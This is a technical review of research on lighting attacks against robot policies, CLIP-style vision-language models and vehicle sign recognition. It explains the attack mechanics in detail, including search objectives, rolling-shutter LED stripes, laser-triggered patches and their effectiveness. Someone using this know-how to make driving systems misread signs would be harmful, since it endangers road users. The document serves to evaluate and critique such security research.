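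Chance failures can be mistaken for the effect of an attack. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) had a physical robot arm put a green ball into a basket from ten fixed starting placements, and ran one block of ten twice by mistake in similar dim light. The arm succeeded seven times in each block, but the outcomes matched at only six placements, so two of the seven placements that worked the first time failed the second time. Under the definition that Li and colleagues use, this would be an attack success rate of 29%, even though there was no attack.

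Cowling's main experiment shows the same thing with more data. Four policies (the models that control the arm) succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in light about eleven times dimmer. Of the 40 pairs of attempts, 29 had the same outcome in both lights, six went from success to failure, and five went from failure to success. Dimming the light barely changed the overall success rate, but it would score 30% as an attack because, under the definition, only the six losses count, out of the 20 original successes.

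The static attack could have reached its score by chance, without finding a harmful brightness, because it gets more tries than the random brightness does. The random brightness gets one run to make the robot fail, while the static attack gets two in every round and stops at the first failure. If each run had a 23% chance of failing, four independent runs would produce at least one failure 65% of the time, slightly more often than the static attack succeeded. Some episodes are harder than others, so reaching that rate by chance would take more than four runs, but Li and colleagues do not report how many rounds they allowed.

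Two of their other results support this explanation. With the smallest step size, at most 1% of the allowed range of brightness, the static attack still succeeded on 51% to 54% of SPOC's object searches, more than twice the rate for a brightness drawn from anywhere in the range. Such small steps could add up to a large change only over dozens of rounds, which would give the robot dozens of chances to fail.

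In a preliminary test, no brightness level was especially harmful to SPOC on average. SPOC ran 200 object searches at each of 21 levels, starting from zero. Its success rate rose and fell without a trend, and the best and worst levels were less than 10 points apart. If all 23 failures under random brightness were due to chance, chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst of 21 such runs.

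The evidence for the dynamic attack is stronger, at least against SPOC. The dynamic attack's combined scores never fall below the static ones, and on SPOC's fetch task the average episode length is identical to two decimal places with and without it. This suggests that Li and colleagues applied it only to episodes that the robot had completed despite the static attack. SPOC's object search had 42 such episodes. Switching the lights once made 3 of these fail, switching them many times at random moments made 27 fail, and switching them without limit at chosen moments made 38 fail. The run with one switch is the closest thing to a control, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 3 and 27, so frequent switching probably does disrupt SPOC. This may be because SPOC uses all its earlier images to choose an action, and its training probably included few sequences that alternate between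 light and dark.

For FLaRe's object search, the same calculation gives 87 survivors. One switch broke 2 of them, random switching broke 1, and switching at chosen moments broke 9. Random switching seems to have had no effect there.

The benefit of choosing the moments is also uncertain, because the computer queries the model twice for its next action and selects the worse answer. If the two answers differ by chance and the robot carries out the previewed action, this selection would push the robot off course even if the lamp had no effect. The paper does not specify whether the robot carries out the previewed action or draws a new one. Running the same procedure with the lamp disconnected would settle the question.

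### Ordinary changes of light in navigation tests

Other simulations have found that changes in brightness reduce navigation models' success only slightly. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026), StreamVLN and JanusVLN lost between 3.2 and 4.3 points of success when the pictures became darker or brighter. *NavTrust* (2026) reports an average loss of 6 to 7 points from mild image faults, such as lens flare and poor focus, and one of its models lost at most a couple of points in low light. Extreme darkness has a larger effect. A model in *LCLA* (2026) fell from 77.1% to 64.6% in very low light, but only to 75.0% in very bright light.

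Training may explain much of this tolerance. *FlowDec* (2026) found that brightness changes and lights-out conditions had minimal impact on navigation models, while fog and snow caused severe drops in performance. It attributes the difference to training pictures that already contain varied lighting. None of these tests searched for the worst lighting, so an attacker might find lighting that does more harm. Their results are consistent with the small differences Li and colleagues found between their 21 brightness levels.

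### Spotlights and dim rooms with real robot arms

The strongest recent physical evidence comes from robot arms. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka used a simulator to search for harmful settings of a coloured spotlight, then tried several candidates on a real arm and kept the most effective. The arm had to pick up a red ball and put it into a black bin. With the SmolVLA model, it succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts without the spotlight and in none with it. With a larger model, π0.5, successes fell from 31 to 10. Automatic exposure and white balance were on throughout.

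This comparison avoids the main weakness of the navigation study. It uses the success rate over all attempts, both in ordinary light and under attack, so chance failures count in both rates. The fall from 27 to 0 is far too large to be due to chance.

Watanabe and colleagues report no physical test with a randomly set spotlight, so it is less clear how much the search for a harmful setting contributed. In their simulator, random spotlights cut SmolVLA's success on three groups of tasks from 81.2% to 15.4%, from 89.4% to 7.8%, and from 58.4% to 22.4%. The optimised spotlight reduced all three to zero. Most of that drop therefore came from simply adding an unfamiliar spotlight. The spotlight was fixed, so the experiment provides no evidence about switching.

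Cowling used the same type of arm and included both SmolVLA and π0.5, yet dimming the room did no measurable harm. The main reason is probably that both cameras were set to automatic exposure. The light on the workspace fell from 519 to 45 lux, but the front camera's picture became only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19%. Cowling did not repeat the test with the exposure locked, which would have checked this explanation. Automatic exposure can compensate for even dimming, but not for a coloured spotlight that lights one part of the scene more than the rest. His sample is also too small to exclude a drop of 10 points.

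A much smaller change in light can matter when the camera does not adjust its exposure automatically. In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a robot arm inside a closed box with eight programmable bulbs and set the camera's exposure and white balance by calibration. They trained a policy to stack three coloured cubes under one lighting setup and tested it 20 times under each of several others. It completed the stack 14 times under the original light, 8 times with the blue light halved, 4 times with all the light halved and twice with the lights on the right halved. In most failures, the arm mislocated a cube and closed its gripper without securing it. With 20 runs per condition, the fall from 14 to 8 could be chance, but the falls to 4 and 2 are hard to explain by chance. Halving the light did more harm here than Cowling's elevenfold reduction, but exposure may not be the only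 reason, because the two studies also used different robots, tasks and training.

In simulated benchmarks, robot arms mostly tolerate lighting changes well. Six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 95.42% success under changed lighting, compared with 58.26% when the camera moved. In *RoboLab* (2026), success stayed between 90% and 100% across changes in shadow and colour temperature and a 500-fold change in intensity. These results seem to conflict with SmolVLA's collapse under random spotlights. One likely reason is the type of light, since a strongly coloured spotlight differs more from ordinary room light than a change in brightness or warmth does. Another is that Watanabe and colleagues trained their SmolVLA without artificially varying the training images.

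*RoboAug* (2026) contains the closest physical test of changing light. It presents a training method that varies the backgrounds of a robot's training pictures, and tests it on real robot arms under 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions, four of which changed over time. On one task, a policy trained with the new method succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 30% for one trained with an older method. Nobody chose those lights to mislead the robot, so the result measures tolerance of unfamiliar lighting. An attacker who could time the changes might do more damage.

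## Shaped and simulated light against vision-language models

The spotlight in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* was a real lamp shining on a workspace, but most research on lighting and vision-language models, which take images and text together, has only altered photographs by computer. Some of these models write captions or answer questions about a picture. Others, such as CLIP, score how well a picture matches each label on a list, so they can classify it without training on those labels.

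In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) searched for lighting that makes CLIP choose the wrong label. Their Illumination Transformation Attack is digital because it relights a photograph, not the physical scene.

### Relighting a photograph

Liu and colleagues build the new lighting from $N$ round spots, usually three. Each spot has a centre $(x_i, y_i)$, an intensity $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$, and fades outwards along a bell curve. At a point $z$ in the picture, the spots add up to

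$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(x_i,y_i)\rVert^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

IC-Light, a generative relighting model, then generates a new version of the scene from the photograph and this map of light. The centres are positions in the picture and have no depth, so an attacker can't tell from the finished solution where in a room to put a lamp. IC-Light can also darken parts of the scene, which an added lamp cannot do.

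With three spots, the search has twelve numbers to set. It is black-box and uses an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. In each round, the computer draws 20 lightings from a probability distribution, relights the photograph with each one, and shifts the distribution towards the most harmful. After 200 rounds it has produced up to 4,000 versions of one photograph. It looks for the lighting with the highest value of

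$$-\log p(t \mid X') - \alpha\, L(X,X') - \beta\, D$$

where $X$ is the photograph, $X'$ the relit version and $p(t \mid X')$ the probability that CLIP gives to the correct label. The term $D$ penalises spots that lie too close together, because otherwise all three could merge into one. The constraint on naturalness is $L$, which measures how far the two pictures differ in the features that a separate, pretrained network extracts from them. The paper prints both penalties with plus signs, which would reward the distortions they are supposed to prevent. The minus signs follow its stated aim.

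The constraint had limited success. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the pictures on a four-point scale. The original photographs averaged 3.65, while the relit ones averaged 2.11 to 2.17, depending on the CLIP model under attack. Pictures from two older attacks, one using shadows and one using patches of natural light, scored between 1.78 and 2.32. By this one model's ratings, the relit pictures were about as natural as those from the older attacks.

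Relighting itself caused much of the harm. On OpenCLIP, one of four CLIP models tested, accuracy fell from 97% to 71% under random spots and to 46% under optimised ones, so random lighting accounts for about half of the drop. Some of that half may come from changes other than lighting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Light as Deception* that IC-Light's standard modes changed the content of pictures as well as their lighting, especially in the background. The random control cannot separate the two effects, because IC-Light also altered the randomly lit pictures.

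Yang and colleagues also used IC-Light, but asked GPT-4o to suggest two colours and a direction of light to suit each photograph. They then adjusted the colours, and after that every pixel of the light map, with white-box access to the attacked model. The BLIP model's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 86.5% to 58.3%.

Using GPT-4o to choose the starting colours made the attack only slightly stronger than choosing them at random. Another model, BLIP-2, was scored on a standard measure of how closely captions match human ones. Its score fell from 1.330 to 0.811 with GPT-4o's colours and to 0.829 with random ones. Adjusting only the colours, the part of the attack that a coloured lamp can best imitate, lowered the score to 1.136, a little over a third of the full drop. The rest of the drop depended on fine detail in the map of light, which no ordinary lamp can cast.

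### One coloured triangle

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues) uses a single triangle of coloured light instead of a relit scene, chosen because it is simple enough to make by hand. The design extends *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which attacked ordinary image classifiers by using a mirror to reflect sunlight in simple shapes.

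The computer places a circle on the picture and picks three points on its edge as the corners of the triangle. Nine numbers define the triangle: two for the circle's centre, one for its radius, three for the angles of the corners and three for the colour. The radius can be at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers no more than about 5% of a square picture.

A genetic algorithm searches for the most harmful triangle. It starts with 50 random candidates and tries each on the model. The better ones become parents, whose numbers the computer mixes and occasionally alters at random to make the next generation. This continues until the correct label no longer comes first, or for up to 200 generations, which would mean about 10,000 trials for one picture. The search minimises

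$$\log p(t \mid I') - H(I')$$

where $I'$ is the picture with the triangle and $H$ the entropy of the model's answer, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels. With the logarithm, a fall from 2% to 1% counts as much as a fall from 80% to 40%, so the search keeps getting useful feedback when the correct label is already weak. This mattered for the result. Meta-CLIP kept 40% accuracy when the search used the plain probability, 28% with the logarithm and 23% with the entropy term as well. The attack is black-box, but the attacker needs the probability of every label.

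Zhao and colleagues tested the triangle on the same 300 photographs that Liu and colleagues had used, ten from each of 30 categories in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The models chose from 80 labels. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | Random relighting | Optimised relighting | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 | 29 |
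| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 | 36 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 | 11 |

The triangle did far more damage than relighting, but it was also less restricted. Liu and colleagues penalized every visible change in their search, while Zhao and colleagues limited only the triangle's size and opacity. They also left the naturalness ratings out of their comparison.

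The two papers measure success differently. Liu and colleagues' 54% for OpenCLIP is the share of all pictures it misclassified under attack, including the 3% it got wrong anyway. Zhao and colleagues' 82% for OpenAI CLIP is the percentage-point drop in accuracy, from 93% to 11%. That drop is about 88% of the pictures the model had classified correctly before the attack.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how often randomly chosen triangles succeed. In an older study, Wang and colleagues compared their own search for the position and shape of a white triangle with a random search. The random search fooled six classifiers on 81.5% of pictures on average, and their own search on 95.1%. If the same holds for CLIP, most of the triangle's success comes from the large number of tries, and a simple guessing program would do nearly as well. The high success rate would then not mean that any single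 patch of coloured light is dangerous.

Triangles are also unreliable for causing a specific error. When Wang and colleagues aimed for one particular wrong label, their shapes succeeded on only 21% of pictures. Sayles and colleagues found a similar limit with stripes, which worked only for labels the classifier was already likely to give.

### Captions and answers

For captions and questions, Zhao and colleagues reused the pictures computed against CLIP and showed them to larger models that write text. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged correct. The brackets give the image encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers.

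| Model | No attack | Random relighting | Optimised relighting | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (OpenAI CLIP) | 64 | 50 | 43 | 26 |
| BLIP-2 (OpenAI CLIP) | 63 | 48 | 38 | 6 |
| BLIP-2 (EVA-CLIP) | 54 | 51 | 33 | 10 |

Every question-answering score in both papers is a whole percentage, though the scores are printed to two decimal places. With 300 questions, about two thirds of them should have ended in .33 or .67, so the test probably used 100 questions. A test of that size is still large enough to establish drops of 38 to 57 points.

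The attack degraded captions less. GPT-4's rating of how well LLaVA-1.6's captions fitted the picture fell from 72.1% to 56.3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the triangle better, but LLaVA-1.5's rating fell 22 points and LLaVA-1.6's fell 16, even though the two models are the same size.

The paper presents these results as evidence that the attack transfers to other models. The transfer is between similar systems, though, because the text-writing models process the picture with the same kind of encoder that the search attacked. If the encoder's output misrepresents the scene, the language model that receives it is unlikely to answer correctly. A model with an unrelated encoder would be a harder test of transfer.

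Some mistakes suggest that the models took the triangle for an object. One described a swan as a kite, another described a tyre as a pink umbrella, and Meta-CLIP labelled a bed "kite". Kites and umbrellas are among the 80 COCO labels, and a crisp, coloured triangle looks much like either. Other errors, such as answering "about 100 bears" when there were three, do not fit this explanation.

### Overlaid light and added light

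A computer can put a triangle on a photograph in ways that a torch cannot. Zhao and colleagues do not print the formula they used. They give the triangle a transparency setting $\alpha$, fixed at 0.5 in the main tests, which controls how strongly the colour covers the scene. Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the newer paper, explain that at $\alpha = 1$ the pure colour replaces the pixel. This points to ordinary blending, the way image software draws a translucent shape:

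$$B' = (1-\alpha)B + \alpha C$$

where $B$ is the original value of the pixel and $C$ the colour of the triangle.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a black triangle turns a pixel of 200 into 100, which no torch can do because a torch can only add light. Coloured triangles also darken some colour channels. A pure red one halves the green and blue of a white wall, turning it strongly pink. A red torch would only add red to a surface that may already be close to the camera's maximum, so the wall would change much less.

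Blending also ignores what the surface is made of. A half-transparent white triangle raises a mid-grey pixel from 128 to about 191 and a nearly black one from 10 to about 132. If the camera uses the standard brightness curve, a torch would have to add about 1.4 times the room light to match the first change and more than 70 times to match the second, so no single torch setting does both. The overlay halves the difference between the two pixels, whereas a torch makes the grey surface much brighter and leaves the black one dark.

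Darkening the image may matter less than reducing its contrast. When Wang and colleagues restricted their triangles to white, which never darkens anything, the average success rate on six classifiers fell only from 98.0% to 95.1%. But the white triangles were still overlays and washed out the detail beneath them.

A very bright torch can destroy more detail than an overlay, because pixels pushed to their maximum lose all of it, while a half-transparent triangle leaves half. But for ordinary torches on ordinary surfaces, the digital scores probably overstate the physical attack, though nobody has measured by how much. Zhao and colleagues could have avoided this problem by working from photographs taken with and without the lamp, as Sayles and colleagues did with their mug.

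### The triangle under a torch

For the physical version, Zhao and colleagues shone a torch through a coloured transparent sheet and a triangular hole in a piece of paper. This equipment costs almost nothing, unlike the projectors that other researchers have aimed at road signs. Zhao and colleagues first filmed an object without the triangle and ran the search on frames from the film. They started the search from the colour that the camera recorded for the sheet, because a sheet of plastic cannot produce every colour. Then they made a cutout of the resulting shape and filmed the object again with the triangle of light on it.

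Each video was shot with a phone on a tripod and lasted five to seven seconds, or roughly 150 to 200 frames at the usual frame rate. The success rate is the share of frames in one video that the model misclassified, and the paper gives it only for selected examples in which the attack worked. All the frames in a video show the same object from the same place, so a high rate means that the error was stable, but it doesn't show how often the attack would work on other objects. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many objects they tried.

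The evidence on captioning and question answering consists of individual examples. Under the torch, one model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. These models answered correctly without the triangle, so the light probably caused the errors. However, the evidence doesn't include a success rate for physical attacks on LLaVA or BLIP-2, or a test of a film with a randomly placed triangle for comparison.

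The order of the CLIP models also changed. OpenAI CLIP was by far the most vulnerable to the overlay, with 11% accuracy, but Zhao and colleagues count it among the models against which the torch attack had lower success rates. Maps of which parts of the picture influenced the model's answer looked much the same with and without the light. The reversal may be due to chance, since a handful of films cannot establish a ranking. But it would also fit with some models being especially sensitive to the washed-out contrast of an overlay, which the torch does not reproduce.

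Wang and colleagues provide more physical data, but on ordinary classifiers and printed photographs. They reflected rectangles of coloured light onto prints of six pictures, using eight colours for each, and photographed the results from two metres away. Sunlight fooled the classifiers in 39 of 48 photographs and a flashlight in 42. The counts were identical for three different networks, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the attack transfers well. However, the networks may have been unable to recognise some of the prints even without the added light, and the paper includes no results for that condition.

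### Was it the first physical attack?

At least two papers described physical attacks on vision-language models before Zhao and colleagues, who call their method the first. *SceneTAP* (2024) describes an attack that places misleading text in real environments, so that the model reads the text and misjudges the scene. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) came out in January, three months before Zhao and colleagues' method, and tested ten multimodal models in digital and physical settings.

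A third example, *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), presents a patch for misleading vision-language models that work with infrared cameras. The patch and the triangle both appeared in April 2026, the patch slightly earlier. Five of the same people worked on both, judging by the author list that *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs* (2026) gives for the patch paper.

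The narrower claim, that this was the first physical attack on these models using visible light alone, is more plausible, since no earlier example seems to be on record. Liu et al. and Yang et al. had studied lighting before, but only in altered pictures.

### Older models and newer ones

The triangle paper appeared in April 2026 but tested models from 2021 to early 2024. OpenAI released the original CLIP in 2021. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 followed in 2023, and LLaVA-1.6 in January 2024. The models that generate text have 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Liu and colleagues tested the same set, and Yang and colleagues tested BLIP-2 and even older models.

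Nobody appears to have published a lighting attack on the leading multimodal models of 2026. The closest recent studies, including *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes* and *SynDORBench* (September 2026), measure how well smaller models perform in poor light that was not designed to mislead them.

*Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming* (2026) tests LLaVA-7B, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny and InternVL3-8B at 17 levels of brightness. It compares them with its own model, which also receives data from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The paper reports that the added sensor kept accuracy steady at every level.

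*SynDORBench* compares models on daytime and nighttime pictures. Many scored above 0.8 by day on a scale where 1 is perfect, but none reached 0.8 at night. Brightening the night pictures with software recovered part of the lost performance. Small versions of Google's open Gemma 3 models had the best results overall and tended to beat the larger ones.

Neither study shows what a bright triangle would do to a leading model. Such a model might describe the triangle as a patch of light, or it might make the same mistakes as LLaVA. The search would also be harder to run, because the genetic algorithm needs a probability for every label and many commercial models return only a written answer. To attack one of those models, an attacker would have to compute the triangle on an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial one. The published results support that hope only for models that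 share a type of image encoder.

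## Modulated light against cameras on vehicles

A car approaching a stop sign photographs it dozens of times from different distances, often in daylight, and its software can compare the results before the car acts. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents GhostStripe, a system designed to cause the same misreading throughout the approach. GhostStripe lights the sign with flickering LEDs, and the rolling shutter of the car's camera turns the flicker into coloured stripes in the image.

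### Why the stripes must stay in place

Sign recognition usually takes two steps. A detector locates the sign and crops it from the frame, then a classifier identifies the type of sign. GhostStripe misleads only the classifier, and the detector still located the sign accurately under the stripes.

Without further control, the stripes would drift across the sign for two reasons. One is timing. The test camera reads its 1,088 rows in 32.6 milliseconds but starts a new frame only every 33.3. A signal as long as the readout, played in an unbroken loop, would shift by about 23 rows per frame and roll through the whole picture in about 1.6 seconds. The other reason is that the stripes follow the rows of the sensor, while the sign moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches. The number of rows the sign covers is

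$$N = R \,\frac{F}{h}\,\frac{H}{Z}$$

where $R$ is the number of rows on the sensor, $F$ the focal length of the lens, $h$ the height of the sensor, $H$ the height of the sign and $Z$ its distance. For this camera, a sign 75 centimetres tall covers about 94 rows at 32 metres and 300 at 10.

GhostStripe therefore matches its repeating light signal to the camera's frame rate, tracks the car with a roadside rangefinder, and stretches the signal as the sign grows larger in the image. The attacker still doesn't know when each frame begins, so the stripes settle at an unpredictable height and the attack is untargeted. A targeted version adds a sensor that the attacker must fit to the camera's power cable beforehand.

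Guo and colleagues want stable errors because a system may treat rapidly changing answers as a fault and hand control to the driver. Stability also matters if the software uses the most frequent answer. The table gives average percentages of frames from drives towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h. The percentages of correct answers are derived from the published error rates.

| Light on the sign | Correct answer | Leading or chosen wrong answer |
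|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| Computed stripes, no timing control | 45.5% | 22.4% |
| Targeted, set for one position of the car | 51.8% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe, untargeted (white-box) | 18.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe, targeted (white-box) | at most 10.5% in any run | 83.2% |

The stripes without timing control, which use the method of Sayles and colleagues, caused errors in more than half of the frames. But the errors were spread over many labels, so on these averages a vote across frames would still return "stop", whereas under GhostStripe it would return a wrong label. Random stripes had almost no effect, so the computed pattern clearly caused the errors here, which is not true of many lighting experiments.

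The paper's headline rates of 94% and 97% come from the best runs. In the untargeted attack, the classifier erred in 81.5% of frames on average, but the median run reached 96.8%, so most runs succeeded almost completely and a few went badly. The height of the stripes probably explains some of the bad runs, since the signal worked at only 87.2% of heights in simulation. Black-box versions did nearly as well on the road, with success rates of 73.4% for the untargeted attack and 82.4% for the targeted one.

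### Distance, speed and daylight

The targeted attack weakened with distance. When the sign first came into full view, at about 32 metres, the classifier gave the chosen label in 46.7% of frames. Within 25 metres, it did so in more than 80%.

Exposure time explains much of this. The outdoor drives used an exposure of 1/1000 s, which spans 33 rows. At that setting, a 75-centimetre sign fits nine independent bands at 10 metres but fewer than three at 32. In a one-tenth scale model of the road, an exposure of 1/500 s limited the attack to the equivalent of 17.5 metres, where the sign again fits between two and three bands. At 1/250 s, the chosen label did not appear at any distance. The attack seems to need about three bands on the sign, so doubling the exposure time roughly halves its range.

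Guo and colleagues argue that cameras on cars need exposures below 1/500 s to avoid motion blur, but they cite a general photography guide rather than settings from real vehicles. Daylight makes such short exposures easy, but it also weakens the effect of the attacker's LEDs. Lighting one sign outdoors took 30 LED units. In the scale model, the attack succeeded less often as the surroundings grew brighter, and the researchers suggest that an attacker avoid signs in direct sun. After dark, the LEDs would provide most of the light on the sign, but longer exposures would blur the stripes, as in a dim room.

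The car's speed made no noticeable difference at 10, 20 or 30 km/h. At 30 km/h, the camera takes about 80 frames between 32 and 10 metres. At 100 km/h, which nobody has tested, it would take about 24, and the equipment would have much less time to follow the car.

The choice of sign mattered more. With a stationary camera 16 metres away, the white-box attack made the classifier read a stop sign as an 80 km/h limit in every frame. The classifier still recognised the distinctive triangular yield sign in 45% of frames under the untargeted attack, and in all frames under the black-box version. Knowing the model also helped much more for some targets than it had on the road. A white-box attack made the classifier read an 80 km/h sign as "stop" in 99.6% of frames, while a black-box attack did so in 10.9%. All these figures come from one small eight-layer classifier trained on German signs.

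The stripes may also be easier to notice than the title suggests. At 20 metres, the targeted attack needs its signal for only about 5.5 of every 33 milliseconds. Unless the lamp stays lit in between, the sign flashes 30 times a second, which people can see. In the untargeted version, the researchers prevent this by repeating the signal to fill the gaps. They leave testing what drivers notice to later work.

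### Patterns projected onto the sign

*Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) describes an older method that avoids the drift by using a projector to cast a computed pattern onto an object. A pattern projected onto a sign moves and grows with the sign in the picture, whatever the camera's shutter or timing.

Colour is the harder problem, because the projector distorts the pattern and each point on the surface reflects it differently. The method models the recorded image as

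$$\mathbf{g} = V\,\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{f}) + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the pattern sent to the projector, $\mathcal{M}$ the projector's brightness curve, $V$ the colour response of each point in the scene and $\mathbf{b}$ the contribution of the background light. The computer searches only for patterns that the projector can produce under this model. It starts from uniform light so that the pattern can also darken points, as with the half-lit bulb in the Pony experiment. On a book, 10 of 15 targeted attacks succeeded with the full model, compared with 3 of 15 for an earlier method that corrected the colour of the whole picture at once.

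Success depended heavily on the object's material. Across four objects, 31 of 64 targeted attacks worked, including all 16 on a cardigan but only 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. Outdoors, the projector made a classifier read a metal stop sign as a 30 km/h limit. The attack failed when the camera zoomed out too far or when its sensitivity was so high that many pixels reached their maximum value.

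Gnanasambandam and colleagues concede that the pattern will be noticed, because it has to be strong enough to survive the losses between projector and camera. They photographed the sign from several positions but not from a moving vehicle. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the visibility problem with near-infrared light and a persistence-of-vision display, in which fast-moving lights appear to form a complete image. It reports high success on two signs with 12 models, at up to 20 metres, but a camera that filters out infrared would record little of the light.

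### A printed patch that a laser switches on

A printed patch on a sign misleads every car whose model it works on, so it is likely to be discovered. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) presents a patch that stays harmless until a laser shines into a particular car's camera. The camera's rolling shutter records the pulsed laser as a coloured band, and the patch causes an error only when that band falls across it in the image. Because it needs a printed patch, this isn't purely a lighting attack, but the laser controls when it works and which car it affects.

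Laser light scatters inside the lens and covers the band with irregular ripples. An earlier simulation had treated this noise as normally distributed, which matched real pictures poorly. Liu and colleagues measured it instead, by averaging $n$ frames taken before the laser came on and $n$ taken after, and subtracting one average from the other in each colour channel:

$$\eta = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum I' - \sum I\right|$$

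Here $I$ is a frame without the laser and $I'$ is a frame with it. The researchers put a black cloth in front of the camera to keep pixels from reaching their maximum value, which would have hidden part of the effect. They then extended the noise to other laser angles and strengths, and optimised the patch over many samples, a form of expectation over transformation.

The table shows the success rates as each part of the method was added. An attack counts as a success only if the model makes an error with the laser on and behaves normally with it off.

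| Method | Hide an object | Create an object | Change a detected object | Change a classifier's label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise the patch only | 10.7% | 0.5% | 14.4% | 35.1% | 15.2% |
| Optimise patch and laser together | 36.9% | 25.1% | 42.8% | 62.3% | 41.8% |
| Add the measured noise | 97.6% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 85.0% | 94.4% |

Training the patch with measured noise raised the average from 41.8% to 94.4%, a larger gain than joint optimisation brought. In these digital tests, a computer inserted the patch and the band into existing pictures. The test band also carried noise, so a patch trained on similar noise had an advantage. But a real lens produces such noise too, and a patch trained without it would probably fail on the road.

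In the road test, the laser stood about 50 metres from a car moving at 5 km/h, and the patch was between 15 metres and 1 metre from the camera. The often-quoted 50 metres is therefore the distance to the laser, not to the patch. Over the best 50 consecutive frames out of about 300, success rates against the detectors the patches were made for averaged 100% for hiding an object, 83% for creating one and 69% for changing one. Over the best 150, they were 98%, 44% and 34%.

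At 50 km/h, the rates were 84%, 52% and 32% when all usable frames were counted, partly because the laser was harder to keep on the camera. A patch meant to create a stop sign had almost no effect beyond 12 metres in a stationary test, and a car at 50 km/h covers 12 metres in less than a second. The "daytime" test took place at 2,237 lux, far dimmer than direct sunlight, which exceeds 100,000 lux and which Guo and colleagues advise attackers to avoid.

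The high success rate for hiding is also hard to attribute to the patch, because the laser alone might hide the stop sign. Liu and colleagues suggest that green laser light destroys the sign's red. Their main comparisons switch the laser on and off with the patch in place, so they cannot separate the laser's own effect from its effect through the patch.

### What ordinary emergency lights do

Flashing lights can disturb a detector even when nobody designed them to. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *PaniCar* after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles. They used cameras from seven commercial driver-assistance systems to film cars fitted with emergency lights, then ran four widely used detectors on the footage.

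With the lights off, the detectors recognised the car in the Tesla footage with more than 90% confidence. With the lights on, three of them repeatedly fell below 40%. One detector's confidence was 98% in a frame without the lights and 3% in a frame with them. Lens flare causes the drop. Bright light scatters inside the lens and changes the recorded colours of the car. This effect requires no rolling shutter and no computed signal.

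In one recording, confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured when pointed at the lamp. A car at 100 km/h travels about 21 metres in one cycle. One detector recognised the car with at least 90% confidence in about 90% of frames under a blue lamp, but its confidence fell below 40% in a fifth of frames under a red and blue lamp.

These lamps were most disruptive in the dark, when long exposures would probably hinder GhostStripe. Confidence stayed high in good ambient light. An attacker could buy such a lamp and would need no access to the model, but could not choose which error the model makes.

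The study does not establish what caused the crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors. They note that driver distraction was a primary cause and that the cars' radar failed to register the vehicles, which also needs explaining. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded inappropriately to flashing emergency lights.

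### From a wrong frame to a wrong manoeuvre

A complete driving system can correct an image model's mistake. Tracking software links detections across frames, maps list expected signs, and radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) can confirm that something is in the way. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues for judging attacks by outcomes such as collisions. It tested three earlier object-hiding attacks on a model of the whole system and found that their limitations kept them from having much effect there.

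Most lighting studies stop well short of such a test.

| Study | Image model | What else the study tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gnanasambandam and colleagues | Classifiers | Nothing |
| Guo and colleagues | Detector and classifier | Nothing |
| Feldman and colleagues | Four detectors | Three trackers |
| Köhler and colleagues | Detectors | Braking of a simulated car |
| Liu and colleagues (L-HAWK) | Detectors and classifiers | A small robot that stops at stop signs |

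The trackers did not make up for the detections lost to the emergency lights. In the simulated car, rolling-shutter stripes delayed braking for pedestrians and cyclists. The small robot responded as the attacker intended more than 80% of the time, but its task was much simpler than driving. Guo and colleagues could not run a comparable test because they knew of no public driving agent that acts on signs it recognizes through its camera. *AD$^2$* (2026) tests existing attacks on two simulated driving agents and scores the whole drive, multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. A car that covers 80% of the route and runs one stop sign scores 64 out of 100.

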